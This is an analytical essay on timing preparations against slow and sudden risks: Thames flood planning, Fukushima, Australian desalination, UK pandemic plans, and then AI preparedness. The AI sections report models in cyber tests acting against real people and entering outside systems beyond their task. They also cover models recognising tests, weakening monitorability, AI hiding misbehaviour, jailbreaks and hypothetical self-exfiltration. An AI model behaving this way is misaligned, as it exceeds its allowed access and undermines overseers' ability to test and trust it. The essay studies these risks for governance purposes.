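The difficult part is r, the rate of sea-level rise. At Southend, the sea rose by an average of about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. For its review, the agency adopted the highest of the government's 2018 projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the rest would require an average of almost 13 mm a year.

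Suppose a measure with a 30-year lead time has to be ready when the sea has risen by 60 cm. At 3.6 mm a year, the sea rises 11 cm in those 30 years, so planners can wait until the rise reaches 49 cm before deciding to start. At 13 mm a year, it rises 39 cm over the same period, so they have to decide at 21 cm. If they set the trigger at 49 cm and the sea then rose at the faster rate, they would have only about eight years to get the measure ready.

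Planners who use an adaptive pathway still need to forecast sea-level rise over the lead time, though that is easier than forecasting it for the whole century. Shortening the lead time also helps, for example by buying land and finishing designs early.

The Environment Agency sets deadlines from projections and revises them as evidence comes in, but keeps the required heights the same. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes monitoring every five years and a full update of the plan every ten.

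### How the dates have moved

The 2021 review confirmed that the sea was rising faster than before, at about the rate assumed in the original plan. The walls were wearing out faster than expected, and the share in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years. The area also had 17% more homes to protect than in 2009.

The Environment Agency published its updated plan in April 2023, a year later than promised. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes. The last column of the table gives what officials reportedly told ministers in 2026, which the agency has not adopted.

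| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls, first stage | 2040 | 2040 | |
| Raise upstream walls, first stage | 2065 | 2050 | |
| Choose the Barrier's upgrade or replacement | 2050 | 2040 | Perhaps very soon |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 | 2050–2060 |

The upstream deadline moved partly because the projection was higher and partly because the agency had underestimated how high spring tides already were. Downstream, better measurement had the opposite effect, because today's storm tides turned out to be lower than the original plan assumed.

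The agency brought the Barrier decision forward because it now allowed 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. It still expected to need the new defence by 2070. The original plan had favoured improving the Barrier or building at Long Reach, but four options now have very similar balances of costs and benefits, including flood storage, which the planners had earlier rejected. The agency will reassess all four by 2030. Barriers with locks are too expensive to justify on current projections, although the agency expects to need one by 2120.

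In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than expected. Construction could take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion. The agency's flood director said only that the agency was "actively assessing options", including upgrading or replacing the Barrier, according to The Greenwich Wire. If the officials are right about the dates and construction takes 30 years, a replacement needed by 2060 has to be decided on by 2030, and one needed by 2050 had to be decided on by 2020.

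None of these changes came from the ice-sheet collapse assumed in the extreme scenario. The Barrier's reported problem is wear, and the 2026 study's projection for 2100 is below the plan's original central case. The planners had prepared for a much higher sea, but they had less warning that the machinery might wear out early and that approvals would take so long.

### Why London could afford to wait

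Waiting was reasonable in 2012 because of several favourable conditions, which an AI planner can't take for granted.

London already had very good protection, but waiting still carried some risk, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding each year adds up to about 4% over forty years. If the annual chance had been 1 in 50, the forty-year risk would have been about 55%, and the agency could hardly have spent decades monitoring tide gauges.

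The danger also grew slowly, and people could measure it. Over a century, the gauge at Southend recorded a sea-level rise of about 15 cm. The agency could combine that record with projections and revise its dates long before the water reached a threshold.

Switching between pathways was also cheap, because raising the smaller defences made sense on all of them. Raising them reduced the risk immediately and gave the planners time to learn before committing billions to a barrier. Postponing a large bill also saves money, because at an interest rate of 3%, setting aside about £1.2 billion today would cover a £5.3 billion bill in 50 years.

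The saving looks smaller now that the estimate for a new barrier has reached £20 billion. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* gives earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. Some of the increase is inflation, and some would probably have emerged whenever engineers designed the barrier in detail. But an analyst who treats the future price as fixed will overstate the benefit of waiting.

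London's wealth also made the decision easier. The city has so much to protect that almost any of the main options would be worth its cost, so choosing a slightly worse one wouldn't be a disaster. But in the outer marshes, the agency judges that few properties would benefit from major upgrades, so it will keep most of the walls at their present height and accept more flooding.

### Signals that come late and reviews that need money

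The number of times the Barrier closes is a poor early warning. It closed 24 times in 2000–01 and 50 times in 2013–14, but it closed more than five times in only eight of its operating years up to 2020. The 2021 review found no statistically significant upward trend in closures. Rosanes reports more than 221 closures in total, and the Barrier was nearing its 200th in early 2021. If that figure is up to date, the Barrier has closed only about four times a year since then. This doesn't fit well with the reports of unexpectedly heavy use, so either the figure is old or something other than closures is causing much of the wear.

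Closures could still increase very quickly. Most of the year's 700 or so high tides are too low to require a closure, but as the sea rises, ordinary tides start to reach the level that does. The *Financial Times* reported an expected 50 closures a year by 2035. Planners who waited for a clear trend in the yearly totals might see it only a few years before the limit, and raising the walls takes much longer than that.

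The count also includes closures for river flooding, when operators shut the Barrier to keep the tide out while heavy rain drains down the river. Only five of the 43 closures by 18 February in the record year of 2013–14 were for tidal flooding, according to Carbon Brief (2014). The agency plans to stop using the Barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, which will move some of the risk to west London. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the sea-level researcher Ivan Haigh warns that the Barrier could reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if those closures continue. Haigh is fairly confident it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stops them, forecasts tides more accurately and raises the walls. The trigger therefore depends on the agency's choices as well as on the sea.

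Reaching a trigger doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's roughly 3,000 fixed defences, and landowners and other organisations look after the rest. A review for London's mayor found that only 9 km of the 126 km of defences west of the Barrier were high enough to last beyond 2050. Rosanes reports doubts inside the agency about whether it can get so many landowners to raise their walls in time.

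Funding is also a problem. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole programme from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, including a new barrier, which is less than officials now reportedly expect the barrier alone to cost. Government grants won't cover the programme, and the agency also has to pay the staff who monitor the estuary and update the plan. A government looking for savings could easily cut that work because doing so wouldn't cause immediate flooding, but then nobody would know when to move to the next step. The agency promised a strategy for filling the funding gap by 2025, but in August 2026 it was still exploring ways to pay for the upgrades.

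Keeping options open also requires land. The agency has identified a 4 km² area of interest at Long Reach and a 7 km² area at Gravesend Reach, and it needs rights to land for every option until it chooses between them. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, so the longer the agency waits, the more likely developers are to build on a site it might need. Its published aim is to secure the land ready for 2050, which would be far too late if the new barrier had to be working by then.

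## What do past cases of over-preparing and neglect have in common?

London's flood planners have kept several options open and revised their timetable as the evidence changed. Planners elsewhere have ignored a danger, overpaid for protection or prepared for the wrong disaster, and inquiries have since worked out what those planners knew at the time.

These cases are easy to misread because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was good. Suppose fifty towns can each pay 10 for pumps that would prevent a flood loss of 100. If each town has a 2% chance of flooding, the expected loss is 2, so none of them should buy pumps. On average one town floods anyway, and its council looks negligent. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 20 and every town should buy them. About forty towns will never switch their pumps on, and their councils will look wasteful. To judge a council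 fairly, we have to ask what it knew when it decided and what else it could have done with the money.

### Fukushima: a warning that waited for more study

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Regulations required the plant to withstand a tsunami of 5.7 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. The water flooded the backup generators, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down.

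TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, already had much higher estimates. In 2008 its analysts calculated that if an earthquake like one in 1896, of about magnitude 8.3, struck off Fukushima, the tsunami would be 8.4 to 10.2 metres high near the plant's water intake and about 15 metres high further inland, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). TEPCO gave the regulator these figures on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. It also promised a fuller assessment, but not for another seven months, the Associated Press (2012) reported.

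In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, the company later called the 2008 work a "trial analysis" that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start, since no such tsunami had begun off Fukushima before. This defence has some merit. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0, far stronger than the one in the analysis, so the analysts got close to the right wave height partly by luck. Companies also receive alarming studies that never come true, and those studies don't lead to inquiries.

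But TEPCO's lower figures were based on weaker evidence. Its maximum of 6.1 metres seems to have come from rough studies of magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, although earthquakes of up to magnitude 8.6 had struck the same coast, according to USC Today's *Fukushima disaster was preventable, new study finds*. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, TEPCO reassessed the plant using a maximum of 5.7 metres, against the published recommendations of some of its own scientists.

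TEPCO also didn't have to believe the 2008 estimate to act on it. If a 10-metre wave had a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving each year and would cause a $100 billion accident, the expected loss was $100 million a year. That would justify installing watertight doors and a spare generator uphill while experts debated a sea wall. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kanoğlu, 2015) points out that the Onagawa nuclear plant was hit by a tsunami of about the same height and survived "remarkably undamaged". This shows that a nuclear plant could survive such a wave, but not what TEPCO could have built between 2008 and 2011, because Onagawa's builders had put it on higher ground decades earlier.

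### Australia's desalination plants: insurance at a high price

During the Millennium Drought, which began in the late 1990s and lasted about a decade, Australian state governments ordered six large desalination plants. After the rain returned, Sydney's plant stood idle from 2012 to 2019, and Melbourne's, completed in 2012, supplied no water until 2017.

The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser, studied these decisions in 2011. It estimated that choosing desalination over cheaper sources would cost people in Melbourne and Perth 3.1 to 4.2 billion Australian dollars over 20 years, according to Eco-Business' *Are we over-investing in desalination?*. Perth has relied heavily on desalination, but the commission thought other sources could have secured the same supply for less. Wendy Craik, who led the inquiry, also thought delaying Sydney's plant could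 have saved about a billion dollars, according to Eco-Business' *Desalination timetable lashed by productivity chief*.

Supporters of the plants call them insurance. A city that runs out of water can't build a plant in a month, and fire insurance isn't a waste just because the house didn't burn down. Even a critic quoted in *Water bills headed same way as energy* (2017) called the plants "a costly response to an immediate challenge" but wouldn't call them the wrong decision at the time. Later events helped the supporters' case. Sydney restarted its plant in January 2019 when another drought drained the dams, and Melbourne used its plant for several years from 2017. Santa Barbara in California had built a plant during a drought in 1991, but the drought ended before the plant was ready. The city brought it back into service in 2017.

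Insurance can still be too expensive, though, and Sydney had a cheaper option. In 2006 its planners proposed planning a desalination plant in advance and building it only if the dams fell to about 30% full. The state government went ahead with the plant in early 2007, when the dams were about a third full and an election was weeks away. Heavy rain came within months. Nobody could have predicted the rain, and waiting must have felt reckless with the dams so close to the trigger, but the government already had a rule for this situation and didn't follow it.

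Governments also treated restrictions on water use as if they were free. The lost use of water alone probably cost more than a billion dollars a year nationally, according to the Productivity Commission's *Australia's Urban Water Sector*. Counting that cost strengthens the case for extra water but doesn't show that the water had to come from the sea.

### Britain's pandemic plan: the wrong worst case

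Britain took pandemics seriously and still prepared badly. Flu was at the top of the government's list of emergencies from 2005 until the eve of Covid-19. For each danger on the list, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. They wrote two scenarios for infectious disease in humans:

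| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic flu | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The figures for a new disease came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. The government's expert advisers had warned that they couldn't estimate how likely or how harmful anything beyond that would be. Nobody wrote a scenario for a disease that spread as widely as flu but wasn't flu. Covid-19 was such a disease. Even with lockdowns and vaccines, it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, a toll the planners had imagined only for flu.

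UK planners had also assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic. Their 2011 strategy planned for half the population to fall ill and 2.5% of those people to die, which is up to 837,500 deaths. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 deaths in the first 15 weeks. In the much smaller scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease, so they never considered what contact tracing would require during a pandemic. They also did not study the side effects of a lockdown, which contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

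Several people had seen parts of the problem. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, recorded unease that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention, and repeated the point to officials twice in 2014. The head of the unit that wrote the assessments told the inquiry that the unit lacked the staff to plan for many pandemic scenarios. The inquiry accepted that flu was the greatest pandemic risk, but rejected the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable, because coronaviruses had already caused outbreaks of SARS and a related disease, MERS.

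A single worst case also makes probabilities easy to misuse. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the yearly chance of a pandemic at 3% and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. That is too high, because the 3% came from counting the three pandemics of the 20th century, and not all of them were as deadly as the worst case. Mark Sedwill, formerly Britain's top civil servant, described a related mistake. He said that in early 2020 the government paid too much attention to whether the worst case would happen and too little to what was likely, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

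In 2024, the inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases. The UK Government (2025) agreed to give more prominence to other scenarios, but kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for general emergency capabilities. The national risk register now lists variations on the main pandemic scenario, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, according to the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*. Planning covers five routes of transmission instead of centring on flu. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials must also show how slower dangers, including AI, would make each emergency worse. The government has started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial method that begins with what the country can do in an emergency rather than how likely the emergency is.

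But the main scenario has hardly changed. Officials still assume that half the population falls ill, 2.5% of those people die, and nothing slows the disease. This gives up to 840,000 deaths, almost exactly the 2011 figure. A single severe number is reasonable for deciding how many masks to store, but it is little help in choosing between border checks, contact tracing and vaccines, because that choice depends on how the disease spreads and what works against it.

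### California's extreme sea-level scenario

California's 2018 guidance on sea-level rise included an extreme scenario called H++, in which the sea at San Francisco rises about 10 feet by 2100 as Antarctic ice collapses. Like the Thames planners, the scientists gave their extreme case no probability, though the guidance estimated a 1 in 200 chance of a rise of more than 6.9 feet if emissions stayed high. It recommended considering H++ for projects such as critical infrastructure, where flooding would be disastrous and later changes difficult.

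In June 2024 the state's Ocean Protection Council adopted new guidance without H++. The highest scenario is now 6.6 feet by 2100, about a third lower than the old worst case, because newer research made such a rapid loss of ice look much less plausible this century. The near-term forecast, which is the one that matters for most buildings going up today, changed only slightly and is still a rise of nearly a foot by 2050 (Ocean Protection Council, 2024).

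This revision doesn't mean that the scientists were wrong to include H++ in 2018. They presented it alongside more likely scenarios and didn't claim to know its probability. The council had also committed to updating the guidance every five years (Kone, 2024, *OPC, OST, and a task force release guidance to help California*), though this update took six. The harm from an outdated worst case depends on what people have already built. An engineer who built a 10-foot wall in 2019 may have wasted a lot of money. One who built a lower wall on foundations strong enough to support a taller one would have wasted much less, and could still raise it if the science changes again.

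A lower worst case can also make people complacent. When the council published a draft with slightly lower sea-level projections, Warner Chabot of SFEI, a San Francisco Bay research institute, stressed that preparing was as urgent as before, according to SFEI's *The State released its SLR projections* (2024).

### Two ways to misjudge a small chance

One common mistake is probability neglect. Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that people react to how terrible an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

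In 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an imaginary electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the answers were $1 and $18. People could evidently use probabilities when the outcome was dull, but hardly did so when it was frightening. In another experiment, researchers vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and people offered about the same amount to remove it even when the risk was ten times larger.

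Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that this leads to "action bias", an urge to do something about a frightening but unlikely danger, especially when officials can get credit for responding. A government facing an election during a drought has that incentive. But the chance that the drought would continue wasn't tiny, so Sydney's plant is at most a partial example.

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a small chance as zero. In 1993 Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey reported an experiment in which people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, many bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, a split that the average bid would not have shown.

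Experience can make neglect worse. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling the outcomes. The samplers gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because many had never seen one. Officials learn about disasters much as the samplers learned about gambles. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official with a 30-year career has a 74% chance of never seeing it.

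TEPCO's argument that no such tsunami had originated off the coast of Fukushima fits this pattern. But its managers also had a financial reason to prefer a low estimate, and we can't tell from an experiment with students which mattered more.

### What a planner can check beforehand

Each failure had at least one warning sign that somebody could have noticed before the result was known. Four cases can't show how reliable these signs are, since nobody has counted the plans that had the same warning signs and turned out well. It is still worth spending a few days checking for them, because a bad plan can last for decades.

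The easiest sign to spot is a plan with only one scenario. A planner can test such a plan by keeping the damage the same and changing the cause. Britain's flu plan would have failed this test if someone had asked how to handle an equally deadly coronavirus with no drug or vaccine. A hospital that has prepared for ransomware could ask what happens if the attackers want to destroy its records rather than collect a ransom. If they could destroy the backups too, the hospital needs a copy they can't reach.

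A plan may also leave out an important cost, and the omission suggests whether officials will do too much or too little. They are likely to overreact if they describe the disaster in detail but never state the price of preventing it, or of a cheaper way to get the same protection. But if they have a precise price for a sea wall and no estimate of what a meltdown would cost, they will probably do too little. The plan should also include the costs of the emergency response. Australian governments overlooked what water restrictions cost households, and British planners overlooked what a lockdown would do to the economy.

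A plan also needs a date for its next review. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy had gone more than eight years without an update when Covid-19 arrived. TEPCO had a review date but no extra protection while it waited, so planners should also ask what would happen if the disaster came first. A review every five years is reasonable for sea level but would be far too slow for AI.

Dissenting estimates are the hardest sign to use, because almost every large decision has critics and many of them are wrong. Planners can't act on every alarming estimate, but they can write down why they rejected one and what evidence would change their minds. TEPCO rejected a high tsunami estimate because no large tsunami had started off Fukushima. Geologists can investigate that kind of claim by looking for sand that ancient tsunamis left inland. If the only recorded reason is that an estimate seemed too extreme,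 or that acting on it would be expensive, someone outside the organisation should review it.

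## Can AI preparations wait for warning signs?

London could postpone its choice of a new barrier because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges measure it. A government might hope to treat AI the same way, spending little now and acting when a warning sign appears. That works only if several conditions hold:

- Someone can observe the sign, and it appears before the harm does.
- The notice it gives is at least as long as the measure's lead time.
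- The measure is ready to start, with plans, money and legal authority in place.
- If the sign comes late, people can repair most of the damage.

### Capability thresholds as triggers

AI developers already have triggers of a kind in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A framework sets a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and the safeguards the company must then have in place. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI rates models as High or Critical. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with firmly committing companies to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards and with naming who decides.

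OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows how this works. As OpenAI words it, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It finds flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help. These must be "zero-day" attacks, which use flaws the software's makers don't know about, and must cover every level of severity.
- It devises a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carries it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

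OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026, as High, one level below Critical. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating. Acting on that possibility is sensible, because a company that waits for proof may not have it until an attack happens.

The safeguards apply at several stages. Before letting staff use Astra, OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation that could block its use. It also monitors the model's complete runs, including its written reasoning. OpenAI trained the public version to resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore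 also watches for risky accounts and makes the model refuse more of their requests.

A company can adopt measures like these quickly because it controls the model. It has much less control over what happens outside.

### Triggers that bind one company at a time

Mengesha argues that the frameworks leave a "coordination gap". A Critical rating commits OpenAI to add safeguards, but doesn't commit hospitals, cloud providers or government agencies to do anything. If the safeguards fail, these organisations may have to discuss their response for the first time during the crisis, without knowing what the others intend to do.

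The frameworks also divide dangers into categories, and some emergencies would span more than one. For example, a cyberattack could disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. An AI system might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, so nobody would be sure how serious the situation was. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans for cases like these.

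Companies have little reason to fill the gap themselves. A company that slows down or pays for standby staff carries the burden itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Committing publicly to a precise trigger also limits what its managers can do later. Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without them.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans covering what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

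The diagnosis is more convincing than the proposed registry. Other fields do assign these duties in advance. The International Health Regulations, for instance, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. But nobody has tried the registry for AI, and a company could protect its bond by filing a vague plan. The registry would also work only if somebody noticed the trigger in time.

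### How fast the sign appeared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the best recent evidence on how quickly AI capabilities advance. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

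AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the Zero Energy cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

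The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated protection but no human defenders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the systems also lacked the latest security updates, and that a configuration error gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer weaknesses to find. However, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and that AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the Astra models can do.

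Even with those caveats, the jump is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for a trend. The sea at Southend took a century to rise 15 cm, but the success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between one model and the next. A trigger set at 10% or 50% would have given no more notice than one set at 100%.

Narrower tests changed much less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the average score for simulated network attacks rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, and the average for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Such small gains can produce a large jump on a long task. Suppose an attack needs 30 successful steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time will complete fewer than 1% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete about 74%. (Real models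 can retry failed steps, so this exaggerates the effect.) Testers could therefore get earlier warning by tracking the separate steps, and set the trigger for preparations well before a model can complete the whole attack.

Irregular also found almost no improvement at avoiding detection, with scores of 51% and 52%. Zero Energy couldn't test this properly because it had no security team. A well-staffed company may therefore have more time than AISI's result suggests, though many hospitals have no one watching their networks at night.

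### Is that enough time to prepare?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). It had released GPT-5.6 Sol one to two months earlier. AISI published its public report on 1 December, when customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for almost three months.

In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest tests while several teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October they had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how they design tests. So a specialist organisation with expert help needed one to two months for the first phase of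 securing its own test environment, about as long as the gap between the two models. Building and securing the Zero Energy network took five months, and nobody depended on it to treat patients during the work.

Most organisations will be slower, because weaknesses that managers have tolerated for years are unlikely to disappear in two months. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations with weaknesses that AI can find, and calls for urgent investment. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, after the Zero Energy result the NCSC considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. None of its advice was new, but it wanted organisations to follow it faster.

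An invented example shows what short notice costs. A group of hospitals can replace its oldest computer systems in 18 months for £10 million. If AI-assisted attacks begin before the work is finished, they cost the group £2 million a month. The warning sign comes two months before the attacks.

If the hospitals wait for the sign and the attacks come, they go 16 months without protection, lose £32 million, and still have to pay the £10 million. If q is the chance that the attacks ever come, waiting costs 42q on average (in millions of pounds), while starting now costs 10. Waiting is cheaper only when q is below 10/42, or about 24%. With 15 months' notice, the unprotected period would shrink to three months, and waiting would be cheaper whenever q is below about 63%.

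The hospitals could also prepare in stages. Suppose they spend £1 million of the £10 million now on listing their equipment, choosing a supplier and agreeing a contract, which cuts the remaining lead time to six months. After a warning, they would pay the other £9 million and lose £8 million during four unprotected months. The average cost in millions of pounds is 1 + 17q, which is the lowest of the three options when q is between 4% and 53%. So short notice doesn't always require buying everything now. But staged preparation is worth much less if the sign is unreliable, because the warning might never come.

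### Can anyone trust the sign?

A company that tests its own model also decides whether the model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models the company had by 15 July. It argues that these models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone having noticed. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report.

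METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. A rating that depends on limited capability may not hold for the next model, and Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

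The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They published more than three months after the date the ratings covered.

METR had much better access for a second review, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting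 information that could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the models crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Such revisions can improve a threshold, but they make a company's trigger less dependable than London's fixed water levels.

Unlike a flood, an AI model can suspect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a recent Anthropic model raised this possibility in the great majority of the institute's alignment tests. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, the test reveals little about how it behaves at other times. Good results are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, although this doesn't show that the model would behave badly outside tests.

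Test results that reveal a dangerous ability remain strong evidence, because a model can hide an ability by failing on purpose but can't break into a network by pretending. Planners should therefore take an alarm such as Zero Energy seriously, and be much more careful about treating a test that finds nothing dangerous as a reason to wait.

Monitoring a model during ordinary use can partly make up for weak tests. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that today's systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. That advantage may not last, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

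People can also miss evidence that nobody has hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during cyber tests. One happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had left out the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are uncommon, but a warning sign noticed after seven months comes too late for a measure that has to start within two months.

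### The case for waiting anyway

Someone who favours waiting can reply that dangerous capabilities take time to cause harm. Companies release models in stages, criminals have to learn to use them, and defenders can prepare in the meantime. Recent events partly support this. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that by late September software makers had issued security updates at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were still exploiting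 familiar weaknesses.

Defenders got a few months, and those who used them to install updates are better off. But little of that time came from companies staggering their releases. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, then planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Most of the time came from attackers' own delay, and attackers now have ready-made hacking software and cheap open models.

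Supporters of waiting also argue that people learn from incidents. AISI did, and its tests are probably safer because of the one that went wrong. But this kind of learning requires that somebody notices the first incident and that it is small enough to survive. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can rely on this, because the possible harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking. A bank can learn from a wave of phishing emails with tolerable losses, but governments would learn from an engineered pandemic only after it had killed people on a huge scale.

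The best argument for waiting is that early restrictions can make bad rules permanent. Anthropic took only two months to loosen Fable 5's biology blocks, but a legislature would have needed much longer. Suppose Parliament had passed a law in October treating any model that couldn't break into the Zero Energy range as safe, expecting the range to remain difficult for years. GPT-6 Astra would already have made the test useless for telling the strongest models apart. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI, partly because the technology changes so fast.

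This is a good reason to keep detailed technical limits out of permanent law. It is a much weaker reason to put off replacing a hospital's old computers, because replacing them restricts nobody and will probably be useful whatever the next model can do.

### Which harms leave time to wait?

The answer depends on the measure as well as the harm, because two measures against the same attack can have very different lead times.

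| Harm | Likely sign | Can the main measures wait for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and small attacks that use familiar methods | Incident reports within weeks | Mostly. Banks can adjust filters quickly and repay many losses |
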